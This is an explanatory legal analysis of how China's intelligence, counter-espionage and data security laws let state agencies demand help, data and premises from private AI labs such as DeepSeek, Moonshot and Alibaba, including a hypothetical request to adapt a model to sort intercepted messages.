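# How China's intelligence, counter-espionage and data security laws bind private AI firms

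## The laws, the agencies and the private labs

Since 2014 China has passed a series of security laws that require companies to help its intelligence services and police, give them access to certain data, and keep their secrets. The laws bind private firms as well as state-owned ones. Some of those private firms now build China's best artificial intelligence, and several say they are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

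If a privately owned company in Hangzhou built the most capable AI system in China and kept it in-house, could the security services obtain it? Would the answer be different if the state owned the company?

Simple answers of "yes" and "no" may turn out to be roughly right, but the claim that no Chinese company is really private is a poor reason for giving them. The statutes show what an officer may demand from a firm, but not how often officers make such demands or what happens to a firm that delays complying. There is much less evidence on those two points.

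### What the labs hold

A private lab is an AI developer whose owners and managers are not appointed by the state. DeepSeek, the best known abroad, grew out of the Hangzhou hedge fund High-Flyer. Moonshot AI in Beijing makes the Kimi models, MiniMax is based in Shanghai, and Zhipu (known to foreign customers as Z.ai) came out of Tsinghua University. The big internet companies Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent and Baidu are also private labs, with far more money and users. The label fits some of these companies better than others. Zhipu, for example, has taken money from state-backed funds. But none of them is a state-run lab, where a state body decides the leaders, budget and research aims.

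A company like this has five things that a security service might want, and some could be transferred much more easily than others.

Model weights, the file of learned numbers that lets whoever holds it run a model, are the easiest thing for a lab to hand over. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion such numbers and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, so it fits on one portable drive. V3 is an "open-weight" model, meaning that DeepSeek published the weights for anyone to download, so no agency needs to demand them. An agency would need to demand weights only for models that a lab has not released.

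User data is just as easy to copy, and it would interest an intelligence service even if AGI never arrived. People share source code, contracts and medical worries with chatbots, and the company also has their account details and IP addresses.

Computing power, by contrast, cannot be copied. A state body that wanted to use a lab's chips would have to take over the machines or get the lab to run its computing jobs. American export controls have made the best chips scarce in China.

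The remaining assets are skilled staff and unpublished research, including training recipes, data mixtures and records of failed experiments. These hardly matter to an intelligence service that only wants to use today's model, but they are probably worth more than the weights to a state that wants to build the next one. A stolen or surrendered model goes out of date within months, while the expertise of the people who made it stays useful for longer.

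### Who would come asking

The Chinese Communist Party directs China's government, and the term "party-state" covers both. An organisation chart therefore often doesn't show whom an agency really answers to.

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. Its work includes foreign intelligence, industrial espionage and the repression of dissidents, according to the Asia Society's *Security* (2024). It is formally a ministry of the State Council, China's cabinet, but the Party's Central National Security Commission, which Xi Jinping has chaired since its first meeting in 2014, sets its policy. A second Party body, the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, coordinates the MSS with the police, the prosecutors and the courts. The head of the Supreme People's Court and the Minister of State Security both sit on the coordinating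 commission, which matters to any firm considering a lawsuit against the ministry.

Provincial and city bureaus do most of the MSS's work, and control over them has shifted. Local Party committees used to appoint the bureau chiefs and pay the salaries (Schwarck 2024, *The Power Vertical*). Between 1997 and 2004, one city bureau in Guangxi spent an average of 40.4 million yuan a year on administration, which was funded locally, and 1.43 million on operations, which the ministry funded. Local officials used that leverage. In 1999, a city bureau chief in Jiangxi complained that they interfered with his scrutiny of foreign investment projects, and that some believed more state security work would scare off investors.

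Since about 2016 or 2017, the ministry has controlled the bureaus' personnel and budgets. Direct evidence of the reform is sparse, as Schwarck admits, and much of it consists of passing remarks in officials' speeches and reports, but those remarks are consistent. Before the reform, a provincial government could have told its state security bureau to leave a favoured local AI company alone. Now it would have to complain to the ministry in Beijing, which it would be much less willing to do.

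The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) runs the national police. It is also a State Council ministry under the same Party commissions, but it carries more political weight than most ministries because its minister usually also holds a higher state rank. It has its own intelligence organs and a political security bureau. Unlike the MSS, it still runs its local forces jointly with local authorities.

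Military intelligence answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* recounts that an early draft of the 2017 National Intelligence Law contained wording that might have loosened that arrangement, but legislators removed it. The military's offensive hackers belong to the Cyberspace Force, which has been directly under the commission since April 2024, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force* (2025).

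The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, cross-border data and public AI services. It issues rules and fines like a ministry but, unlike the other agencies, is not part of the State Council. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes it as one institution with two nameplates, the CAC for state purposes and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission for Party purposes. Xi headed that commission from 2014. In March 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Cai Qi, the Party's fifth-ranking official, had taken over. Trivium China's *Cai Qi rules China's cyberspace* (2024) also covers the change.

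The Intelligence Law names none of these bodies. It gives its powers to "national intelligence work institutions", which the Government of Canada takes to mean the intelligence arms of the MSS, the MPS and the military. That reading does not include the CAC, whose power over labs comes from deciding whether a chatbot may be offered to the Chinese public and whether sensitive data may leave the country.

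### What counts as national security

The agencies' powers come attached to a purpose, national security, so a lot hangs on how far that phrase stretches. It stretches very far.

On April 15, 2014, Xi set out a "comprehensive" concept of national security (now usually translated officially as "holistic"). The Government of Canada counted eleven areas in it. By May 2025, the list had grown to twenty in the State Council Information Office's white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*. The list includes the economy, finance, and science and technology, and its last two entries are artificial intelligence and data. It is open-ended: "The scope adjusts dynamically as the country develops." Political security comes first, and for China that means above all keeping the Party in power.

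The white paper denies that any of this amounts to over-securitisation, or that China seeks absolute security. The denial may be sincere, but an unreleased frontier model clearly falls under at least three of the twenty headings, and probably every commercially important technology falls under at least one. The white paper also promises to mobilise resources nationwide to develop core technologies for security needs, and to speed up the use of new technology in security work. It therefore treats AI as both a technology to protect and a tool for security work.

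Xi's concept of national security is more than doctrine because the statutes refer to it. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, pointed out that Article 2 of that law ties intelligence work to the concept, which brings virtually any issue within the law's reach. The Party can therefore widen the law's practical scope by adding to the list of domains the concept covers, without the legislature amending the law.

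### The sequence of laws

China's 1993 National Security Law dealt mostly with counter-espionage. In 2014 the legislature repealed it and passed a revised version under a more accurate name, the Counter-espionage Law. The law firm Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance* calls the 2014 version somewhat hasty, which helps explain why the legislature thoroughly rewrote it in 2023.

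Much more came in between. Sussman (2025), in *A Roadmap of China's National Security Laws*, lists 16 laws that the white paper treats as key and adds 17 other laws, regulations and official documents. For an AI lab, these are the ones to know:

| Law | In force | What it means for a firm, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-espionage Law | November 2014 | A duty to help prevent and stop spying |
| National Security Law | July 2015 | A general duty to support security bodies |
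| Cybersecurity Law | June 2017 | Network operators must cooperate with the police and state security |
| National Intelligence Law | June 2017 | Organisations and citizens must support intelligence work |
| Data Security Law | September 2021 | Protected classes of data, and limits on sending data abroad |
| Counter-espionage Law, revised | July 2023 | A wider definition of espionage |
| State Secrets Law, revised | May 2024 | Secrecy duties that extend to a lower class of "work secrets" |
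| Cybersecurity Law, amended | January 2026 | Heavier penalties, and an article on AI |

The 2014 Counter-Espionage Law was mainly about keeping foreign spies out. The 2017 Intelligence Law obliges people to help China's intelligence services collect information, which Tanner saw as a shift from defence to offence.

The laws may have changed less in practice than the headlines suggested. The Government of Canada reads much of the legislation as writing down what the services had long done, and Sussman remarks that the authorities could coerce people into cooperating without any such provision. If that is right, repealing the Intelligence Law would not make a Chinese lab safe from its government, and the text of the law is weak evidence of how the services behaved before and after it. But the statutes did make it harder for a manager to say "we have no legal duty to do this" than it was in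 2013.

### Where the details are, if anyone can find them

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out the ranking of Chinese legal rules. The Constitution is highest, followed by statutes, which the Congress or its Standing Committee passes, then State Council regulations, then ministry rules. In the data field, the Data Security Law is a statute, the Network Data Security Management Regulations come from the State Council, and individual ministries have written measures for their own industries.

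The ranking gives firms some protection on paper. Only a statute may create crimes, restrict personal freedom or provide for the requisition of private property, so the MSS could not write a rule letting itself seize a lab's servers. A ministry also may not add to a company's duties without a basis in some higher rule. But a sufficiently broad statute provides a basis for almost any duty. If the law already obliges every organisation to "support" intelligence work, a ministry can write very demanding rules about what support involves and still claim to be only implementing the law.

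The security statutes are broad, even though the Legislation Law requires provisions to be "explicit, specific, issue-targeted and enforceable". Sussman describes the National Security Law as a compendium of policies with few operative provisions. Chinese laws are often drafted this way. The legislature states the duty and officials work out the content later, which leaves them plenty of room to adapt it. The later rules can be hard to predict from the statute. According to the Government of Canada, the detailed regulations for the 2014 Counter-espionage Law, which appeared in December 2017, treated "fabricating or distorting facts" in publications that endanger state security as an espionage-related offence.

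Supporting rules can take years to arrive. When a statute orders one, the National People's Congress allows a year to write it, but an agency that misses the deadline only has to explain why to the Standing Committee. The CAC published a draft of the network data regulations in November 2021, and the final version took effect in January 2025.

The government has to publish its regulations and ministry rules, but the Legislation Law does not cover Party directives. According to DigiChina, China's Supreme People's Court held in 2018 that the rules on open government information generally do not require the authorities to disclose Party documents, or documents that the Party and the government issue together. The ruling matters a great deal for a body like the CAC, which is both a Party office and a regulator.

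On July 2, 2021, the CAC opened its first ever cybersecurity review, into the ride-hailing company DiDi, which had raised $4.4 billion in New York two days earlier. The published rules did not appear to call for a review of a foreign share sale, so DiDi's lawyers could not have foreseen this one from reading them. Eight days after opening the review, the CAC published a draft rule that did call for such reviews. The review lasted more than a year and ended in a $1.2 billion fine. The CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds but gave journalists a long list of DiDi's violations, so the fine was not baseless. Still, DigiChina suspects that the motive was more political than a concern for data.

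The gap is even wider for the Intelligence Law. Tanner warned in 2017 that officials might keep its implementing rules secret or restrict them to "internal circulation". Eight years later, Sussman found no implementing provisions for the law's central duty to support intelligence work. A company trying to work out its obligations to the MSS cannot tell whether the rules are unwritten or just unpublished.

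## The duty to support intelligence work under the National Intelligence Law

The official Chinese text of the National Intelligence Law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), has only 32 articles. Most of the foreign argument about it concerns one sentence in Article 7, which obliges every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work. That sentence alone is too vague for a firm to know what help it must give, so the firm has to read it alongside about a dozen other articles on who may ask for help, for what purpose and with what powers.

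The drafters left few clues about what they intended. According to NPC Observer's *25th Session Watch Pt. 2*, a post on a blog that follows China's legislature, the State Council submitted the bill and Chen Wenqing, then Minister of State Security, explained to legislators why his agency needed the powers it stood to gain. State media then reported nothing about the bill's content for at least four days, which was unusual even for a security law. According to Jones Day's *A New Chinese National Intelligence Law Is on Its Way* (2017), the public had less than three weeks to comment, from May 16 to June 4, 2017. The law was in force by the end of June.

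The National Intelligence Law has barely changed since it was passed. An amendment in April 2018 updated a list of government departments in Article 24 and apparently changed nothing else. JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), a translation by Japan's trade promotion agency, still listed the 2018 version as current in March 2026.

### Who may ask, and for what

Under Article 5, the "national intelligence work institutions" that hold the law's powers are state security organs and the intelligence arms of the police and the military. "State security organs" is the standard legal name for the Ministry of State Security and its local bureaus, so the powers extend to an officer of the Hangzhou bureau but not to a police detective investigating fraud. The article also obliges other state bodies to work closely with the intelligence institutions, so the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could arrange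 a meeting between intelligence officers and an AI lab. A lab that depends on the CAC's permission would probably attend.

The purposes are less clear, because two articles describe them differently. Article 11, the more specific of the two, requires the agencies to collect information about acts that harm China's national security and interests, so that the state can prevent, stop or punish them. A foreign organisation or person must have committed, instigated or funded the act, or colluded in it with someone in China.

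Article 2, which invokes Xi's concept of national security, does not mention foreigners. It describes intelligence work as informing major national decisions and helping to prevent risks to national security. The interests it protects include state power, territorial integrity, public welfare, sustainable development and "other major interests". Amnesty International's *Submission to the NPC Standing Committee’s Legislative Affairs Commission* (2017) objected that nearly identical wording in the draft could cover anything of interest to intelligence agencies.

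The words "and interests" make even Article 11 wider than it first looks. American export controls on AI chips are acts of a foreign government that, in Beijing's view, harm China's economic interests. An intelligence officer could therefore make a decent case that Article 11 covers finding out what the US Commerce Department plans to restrict next. Article 10 lets the agencies work both inside China and abroad, using whatever "necessary" methods the law allows.

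### Who has to help

Article 7 obliges any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep any intelligence work secrets they learn. In return, the state promises to protect those who help. Article 14 turns this general duty into particular demands by allowing agencies that are lawfully doing intelligence work to require necessary support, assistance and cooperation from the organisations and citizens concerned. The Chinese verb rendered here as "require", *yaoqiu* (要求), can mean either "request" or "demand". Du and Yu (2020) translate it as "require" in *China Laws Portal*, while Tanner translates it as "demand".

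Compelled assistance is help that a firm is legally bound to give a security body, and Article 14 is its main basis in this law. Article 12 provides a gentler route by letting the agencies set up "cooperative relationships" with individuals and organisations and entrust work to them. The verb for "entrust", *weituo* (委托), is also used for engaging a lawyer or commissioning a contractor. It suggests an agreement, though a firm would agree knowing that the agency could fall back on Article 14.

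The final text of the National Intelligence Law lists only organisations and citizens, which leaves open whether "organisation" includes a private company. The draft of May 2017 explicitly listed enterprises. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a report by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, translates the draft's list as "state organs, armed forces, political parties, social organizations, enterprises, public institutions and citizens".

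Tanner saw the edit as a retreat by drafters who had tried to put explicit demands on companies and then had to accept a softer version, although Tanner doubted that it would bring foreign businesses much relief. Hanna Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's National Knowledge Centre on China, argues instead that the legislature deliberately stopped listing types of organisation so that the duty would cover all of them. Mannheimer Swartling had reached the same view in a 2019 report, which Carlsson draws on, so the two readings are not really independent.

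Carlsson is almost certainly right about the scope of the duty. A company is an organisation in ordinary Chinese, as it is in English, and it would be strange for a law to bind every employee of a firm as a citizen but not the firm itself. Tanner could still be right about the motive. Foreign governments can easily quote a sentence that names enterprises against Chinese exporters, and officials in Beijing may have wanted to avoid that. Nobody outside the process knows, because the drafters never explained the change.

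The word "enterprises" survives only in Article 24, which neither author mentions. The article obliges *state-owned* enterprises to help place people who have assisted intelligence work and need resettling, for example in a new job. This is the only line in the law that treats state-owned companies differently from private ones, and for every other purpose both are organisations.

Article 8 is supposed to balance the duty to support intelligence work. It requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. This clause was Article 7 in the draft, so comments on "Article 7" from the spring of 2017 may be about it rather than the current Article 7. A lab could cite Article 8, but the clause protects only lawful rights, meaning those that remain after other provisions, including Article 14, have limited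 them.

### What officers may enter, take and borrow

Under Article 16, an officer on a lawful task who has obtained approval and shown credentials may enter restricted premises, question people, and consult or take relevant files, materials and articles. A machine translation of the 2017 text, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), omits the approval requirement, so a reader who relies on it would think the officer only has to show credentials.

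The approval may not be much of a safeguard. Amnesty International complained that the draft law didn't describe the approval process or require an independent court to review each case. The final version has the same gaps and refers only to "relevant state provisions". The officer has to show the firm a badge, but not the approval.

Tanner describes an unnamed corporate cybersecurity specialist who worried, shortly before the law passed, that officials could turn up at a firm's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical cooperation. The officials would need approval as well as badges to search the firm's filing cabinets. They might be able to demand technical cooperation without either, because that demand would rest on Article 14, which mentions neither approval nor credentials.

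Article 17 allows officers to take priority use of an organisation's vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, or requisition them, and to install their own equipment there if necessary. Afterwards, the agency must return what it took, pay the required fees and compensate for any losses. Unlike Article 16, Article 17 sets out no approval step and refers only to work needs and state provisions.

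Computers are not on the list of property that officers may requisition. Chinese drafters who want to keep a list open usually end it with *deng* (等), roughly "and so on", as they did in Articles 18 and 24 of this law, but they didn't do so here. An officer might argue that a server is communications equipment, or might requisition the building that houses the servers. But the law does not authorize officers to requisition computing power as such, which matters to a lab whose scarcest asset is its chips.

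The word for data, *shuju* (数据), does not appear in the law either. The text of Article 7 does not prohibit companies from withholding data from intelligence agencies, although Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok a threat to US national security* (2024) describes it that way. That description may be a fair guess at the result. To obtain a lab's files under this law, an officer would rely on Article 16, which requires approval and credentials, and would have to treat a database or model weights as "materials". Other statutes give clearer powers over data.

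Article 19 forbids the intelligence agencies and their staff from leaking trade secrets or personal information. This protects a lab against an officer who sells its training recipe to a competitor, but it is much less clear that it protects the lab against the Ministry of State Security (MSS) itself. The law doesn't specify whether the MSS would be leaking the recipe if it passed it to a military research institute, or cooperating with another part of the state as Article 5 requires.

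The secrecy duty on the firm's side has fewer limits. Article 7 applies to anyone who knows an intelligence work secret, even if they never agreed to help, so an engineer who overhears a request has the same duty as the manager who receives it. The law sets no end date for the duty and makes no exception for disclosure to lawyers, investors, customers or a parent company. Article 7 protects "intelligence work secrets", a broader category than in the matching penalty clause, Article 29, which covers only *state* secrets connected with intelligence work.

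Outsiders therefore have no good way to count requests. A Chinese lab that wanted to publish the number it had received would first have to be sure that the number was not a secret. A company's statement that it has never had such a request may be true, but a company that had received one would have to say roughly the same thing.

### Active help, or just staying out of the way?

Tanner compares the verbs in the National Intelligence Law and the 2014 Counter-espionage Law to argue that the newer law marked a move from defence to offence. The 2014 law required firms to "prevent and stop" espionage, which they can mostly do by locking their doors and reporting suspicious visitors. Those measures don't "support" the agencies' own collection of information, as the newer law requires.

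In *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024), Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale who founded the website China Law Translate, doubted that the drafters intended Article 7 to make people actively gather or share information. The duty applies only "in accordance with law", and those laws might include China's privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law. The law never defines "intelligence", but Daum thought the best clue to its meaning was Article 11, which is about foreign threats. He also pointed out that the law punishes obstruction but sets no penalty for simply failing to help.

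"In accordance with law" is the best of these points, and the drafting history strengthens it. In Mannheimer Swartling's translations, the phrase appears in the final version of the sentence but not in the draft. If the translation of the draft is faithful, somebody deliberately added it between May 16 and June 27, 2017. Foreign writers tend to omit it. Carlsson's Swedish quotation of Article 7 leaves it out, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *TikTok's Identity Crisis* (2025) ends its quotation before the phrase.

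The phrase "in accordance with law" in Article 7 may refer to the Intelligence Law itself, and Article 14 of that law lets the agencies require help. The phrase can therefore limit how an agency asks, and perhaps stop it from asking for something that another statute forbids, but it can't plausibly remove the duty in Article 7 altogether.

The law doesn't define "intelligence", and Tanner and Daum draw different but reasonable conclusions from the omission. Tanner contrasts the law with Executive Order 12333, the main American rulebook for intelligence collection, which defines its terms at length and lists prohibitions, and concludes that the Chinese law is broader. Daum sees the omission as a reason not to assume the worst. In a meeting between an officer and a manager, though, the officer's definition will probably prevail.

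Article 11 partly supports Daum's argument. It is the only article that describes the information the agencies must collect, and its wording concerns only preventing, stopping and punishing. But it does not limit them to collecting that information, and Article 2 gives them the much wider task of informing national decisions.

Two other articles bear on the dispute, and they support opposite sides. Article 12 favours Daum's reading. It lets the agencies form cooperative relationships and entrust people with tasks, a power they would hardly need if Article 7 already obliged everyone to do intelligence work on request. This suggests that spying itself is left to people who have agreed to do it.

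Article 25 favours Tanner. It provides for people who are disabled or killed as a result of "supporting, assisting and cooperating with" intelligence work, and those are the same three verbs as in Article 7. People do not often die from merely staying out of an officer's way. The drafters evidently pictured some helpers doing something active and occasionally dangerous. (They may have been thinking mainly of the recruits in Article 12, which would weaken the point, but they didn't limit the article to them.)

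Overall, the law's text supports Tanner on the point that matters most to a company, that once an agency has asked, "support" can include doing things as well as permitting them. The text supports Daum on unprompted help, since no article clearly obliges a firm to seek out intelligence and hand it over. Like Sussman and Carlsson, Daum doesn't think the wording matters much anyway, because a firm would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services whatever the law said.

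The Chinese government rejects the alarming reading of the law. Its officials usually answer foreign critics by citing Article 8, arguing that the critics quote the duty to help and ignore the duty to respect rights. In March 2019 Li Keqiang, then premier, went further, saying that asking Chinese companies to spy on other countries would be inconsistent with Chinese law, and that the government had not done it and would not. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued on more legal grounds in the *Financial Times* that intelligence work under the law must be defensive and that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying.

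This view has some support. Article 11 is framed defensively, and the official explanation of the draft, as Amnesty International quotes it, gives the law the modest aim of helping to "link up" existing security statutes. Li's claim about the law is harder to accept, because Article 10 expressly provides for intelligence work abroad, Article 14 allows agencies to require help with intelligence work, and no article exempts work abroad from that requirement. If the government promises not to use this power, it still has it, and whether it has kept the promise can't be determined from the statute.

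### Outside China

Most large Chinese AI companies have users, staff or subsidiaries in other countries, but the National Intelligence Law has no clause specifying where it applies. By contrast, the 2016 Cybersecurity Law expressly applied to networks "within the territory" of China.

Mannheimer Swartling's report is the most careful attempt to fill the gap, but it has a large limitation, stated on its front page. It is based on a literal reading of an English version of the law, interpreted through public international law, and does not try to establish what the law means within the Chinese legal system. International law can indicate which Chinese claims other countries ought to accept, but it is a poor guide to what an MSS officer believes the law allows. Huawei's Chinese lawyers had already argued that the law had a narrower reach.

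The case for applying Article 7 abroad is strongest for Chinese citizens. International law lets a state regulate its own nationals wherever they live, and Article 7 covers citizens without mentioning residence, so Mannheimer Swartling concludes that it could apply to a Chinese engineer in London or San Francisco. The engineer might then face a demand that would be a crime to obey under local law. Carlsson adds that China does not recognise dual nationality, so it still regards a person who takes a second passport without giving up the first as solely Chinese. Giving up the first may not end China's claim either. Chinese authorities maintain that Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen, has resumed Chinese citizenship, which Sweden disputes.

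Citizenship may matter less than this legal argument suggests. Carlsson points out that the Chinese authorities can pressure someone with parents or property in China, whatever passport they hold. Without such ties, a person is hard to pressure.

The law applies to a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary, which is an organisation in China, but not to its parent. The parent has no Chinese nationality, and the subsidiary has no power to give it orders. However, the American counterintelligence centre NCSC (2023) warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese nationals who work locally for US firms to assist intelligence efforts.

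The hardest case, and the one that matters for AI labs, is a company in Singapore or the United States with a Chinese parent. Mannheimer Swartling thinks the National Intelligence Law could apply directly to the subsidiary, since a company's nationality usually follows its headquarters and nothing in the text rules out covering a whole corporate group. This is the weakest part of its report. The argument relies partly on a rule under the Counter-espionage Law that counts a foreign organisation's branches in China as part of that organisation. That rule gives little support for a claim about Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

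The report's argument from corporate control is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on the law applying abroad. An intelligence agency can make its demand to the parent company in Beijing. The parent can then instruct the subsidiary, as any owner may, and replace local managers who object. The replacements might be Chinese citizens, whom Article 7 covers personally.

Separate legal entities run TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, but Western policymakers find it hard to ignore the apps' shared origin, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. For an AI lab, legal separation gives users little protection if engineers in Beijing can log in to the Singapore company's servers. If they can't, the parent has to give an order that somebody in Singapore could refuse, report or leak.

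### An officer with messages to sort

Suppose an officer from the Ministry of State Security visits a private lab in Hangzhou. The ministry has intercepted far more messages than its analysts can read, and the officer wants the lab to adapt one of its language models to sort them by importance. This is an ordinary use of the technology, and the request is much more likely than a demand for a superintelligence.

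If the model is open-weight, the ministry doesn't need to ask for it. But its own staff would lack the skill to adapt it well, so the officer is asking for engineers' time, and possibly for chips.

The officer belongs to a state security organ, so Article 5 is satisfied. The interception rests on Article 15, which allows "technical reconnaissance", the Chinese legal term for wiretapping and similar surveillance, after a strict approval procedure. The lab takes no part in that procedure and has no right to see the approval or to know whose messages were intercepted. If they came from employees of a foreign chip company, Article 11 could well cover the work. If they came from Chinese workers planning a strike, with no foreigner involved, the officer would have to rely on the broad language of Article 2. The lab's engineers might be able to tell which from the test data, if the ministry let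 them see any.

Article 22 closely matches the request because it requires the agencies to use science and technology to get better at identifying, screening and analysing intelligence, which the sorting model would help them do. That duty falls on the agencies, not on companies, so the officer also needs Article 14 to obtain the lab's help. Article 14 applies because sorting intercepts is intelligence work and adapting a model for it is assistance.

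A manager who wanted to object could argue that the lab's help is not "necessary" under Article 14 if a state-owned contractor could do the job or the ministry could manage with a slightly worse model. The law has no test for necessity and names nobody to apply one, so the officer decides in the first instance. Daum's reading would not help the manager much, because Daum doubts that companies must gather or share information, and this lab would be writing software instead.

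The officer may also want to see the lab's unpublished notes on how it trained the model. With approval and credentials, Article 16 allows that, and it allows the officer to question the people who wrote them. The ministry would probably not want to process secret intercepts on a commercial cloud, so it could install its own machines in the lab's building under Article 17 or ask the engineers to come to the ministry. No article deals with borrowing staff, but Article 14 applies to citizens as well as organisations, and Tanner warned that officials might use this to approach a company's employees one by one. An engineer might then work on the ministry's model in the evenings and have a duty under Article 7 not to tell their employer.

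The law's provisions on payment have gaps. The state pays for premises it borrows (Article 17), compensates for property losses (Article 25), and may reward major contributions (Article 9). No article sets a rate for the time a firm's engineers spend assisting intelligence work, or makes clear whether a delayed product launch counts as a property loss.

The text also does not cover who owns the adapted model, whether the lab must update it when a better base model comes out, or whether the lab must remove safety training that makes the model refuse to process private messages. A careful founder would want a contract that settles these questions, and the ministry would want the engineers to do good work, which is difficult to compel. The ministry would therefore probably present such a request as an offer of work under Article 12.

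## State access to company data under the Data Security Law and Cybersecurity Law

The National Intelligence Law never mentions data, so an intelligence officer who wants a lab's chat logs under that law has to treat them as "materials". The Data Security Law of 2021 removes this difficulty by letting the police and state security obtain data from companies. It also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the government's permission.

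The legislature published a first draft of the Data Security Law in July 2020. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* (2020) suggested that the clause on state access might be a step towards limiting the Intelligence Law. If so, the statute would have given private labs some protection, although it otherwise adds to their duties.

### What officers may obtain

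Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, police and state security organs that need data to safeguard national security or investigate a crime must go through "strict approval procedures", in line with state rules. The organisation that holds the data must then cooperate. The draft law had nearly the same clause, numbered Article 32. DigiChina translated *diaoqu* (调取), the verb for obtaining the data, as "consult", but it is closer to "retrieve", so officers may take a copy.

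A police detective investigating fraud can request data under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, but not under the Intelligence Law. Article 35 doesn't mention the military, so a military intelligence officer would have to rely on the Intelligence Law, or get the police or the Ministry of State Security to make the request.

Article 35 does not limit how much data an agency can obtain. The agency does not have to name a suspect, a period or a type of record, so the article covers both one user's chat history and every conversation on the service. The agency must "need" the data, but it decides for itself what it needs.

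### Whether the approval step limits the Intelligence Law

DigiChina reasoned that Article 14 of the Intelligence Law has no safeguards, whereas the new clause at least described a lawful way to obtain company data. There is a reasonable legal argument for this view. Under the Legislation Law, when two statutes from the same body conflict, the newer prevails over the older and the specific over the general. Article 35 is both newer than Article 14 and more specific about data, so a lawyer could argue that an officer who wants data needs strict approval, even if Article 14 alone would have let the officer simply ask.

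The Data Security Law's wording also gives labs slightly more protection. Its phrase about strict approval is the same one that Article 15 of the Intelligence Law uses for wiretapping, while Article 16, on taking files, requires only "approval". On paper, the 2021 law raised the standard for obtaining a lab's user data from the one for taking files to the one for wiretapping.

The Data Security Law does not make Article 35 the only route to data. The MSS could argue that the two statutes do not conflict, because one creates the duty to help and the other sets out the procedure. If it were unclear which prevailed, the legislature's Standing Committee might have to decide, but a lab manager dealing with an officer in person is not going to ask for a ruling.

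Article 35 of the Data Security Law does not name who approves a demand for data, and it leaves the procedure to unspecified state provisions. DigiChina also asked which rules would govern the approval, what oversight would exist, and how a company could contest a demand. The Ministry of Public Security's 2019 rules on electronic evidence partly answer these questions for ordinary criminal cases. The head of the unit handling the case, who is the investigator's own superior, can approve a retrieval, and the company receives a written notice describing the data.

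Article 35 provides no way for anyone outside the state to check that approval was given. It does not involve a judge, and it does not require the officer to show the firm the approval, anyone to tell the user afterwards, or the agencies to publish how many requests they make. A firm that receives a notice can check that it has a stamp, but not whether anybody weighed the request before stamping it.

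The approval step in Article 35 probably gives a lab some protection from a corrupt or careless officer. A superior who has to sign a request may turn down a sloppy one, and an officer who wants to read a business rival's chats has to deceive a colleague first. The step gives very little protection from the ministry, because the ministry approves its own requests.

### Data going abroad

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars companies and people in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the approval of the Chinese authorities. The draft version, Article 33, mentioned only law enforcement, but the final text also covers orders from foreign courts, including orders in civil cases.

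If an American judge in a copyright case orders a Chinese lab to produce training records stored on servers in Hangzhou, the lab must get the Chinese government's permission before complying. If the government refuses or doesn't reply, the lab must break either American or Chinese law.

Other governments also legislate on cross-border data. DigiChina grouped the clause with the American CLOUD Act, under which US authorities can demand data that US providers hold abroad, and the EU's E-Evidence framework. Still, when a Chinese lab stores foreign users' data in China, Chinese police have easier access to it than foreign police do. Chinese police can obtain a German user's chats with their own government's approval, while German police need Beijing's approval.

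Article 36 does not cover data transfers to foreign companies. A lab that sends data to an American business is instead subject to the data export rules, which require a security assessment before certain kinds of data leave China. This distinction became important in 2026.

Unlike the Intelligence Law, the Data Security Law has an express clause on conduct abroad. Article 2 creates liability for data activities outside mainland China that harm its national security, the public interest or the lawful interests of its citizens and organisations. DigiChina called the draft version one of the most concerning parts of the law for outsiders, but said it might go unused. The clause could apply to a Chinese lab's subsidiary in Singapore, but it only punishes harmful conduct and doesn't oblige the subsidiary to hand anything over.

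### Important data, core data and the security review

How strictly the Data Security Law restricts data depends on the data's class. Article 21 grades data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, leaked or misused it. Important data is the broader of the two protected classes, and national, regional and industry authorities draw up catalogues of it. Core data, the more strictly regulated class, covers data bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. The draft article that DigiChina translated did not include core data, so the drafters added it at some point in the following year.

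Officials had struggled for years to define "important data". A 2017 guideline listed 27 categories, but practitioners and scholars still found them vague. Zuo Xiaodong, who was leading work on a national standard in 2020, gave data on strategic food reserves as an example, but that is an easy case and doesn't help much in deciding whether a chatbot's data is important.

The legal scholar Hong Yanqing, whom DigiChina cites, saw the draft as shifting control over data classification from companies to the state. Companies had previously classified their own data, mostly by the risk to themselves. Hong thought this neglected harm to others and left regulators facing a different scheme at every firm. Under the new system, companies still have to work out which of their files match the state's catalogues.

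The State Council's 2025 network data regulations define important data as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. The regulations also extend some of the duties for important data to any firm that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people, which certainly includes the firms behind the most popular Chinese chatbots.

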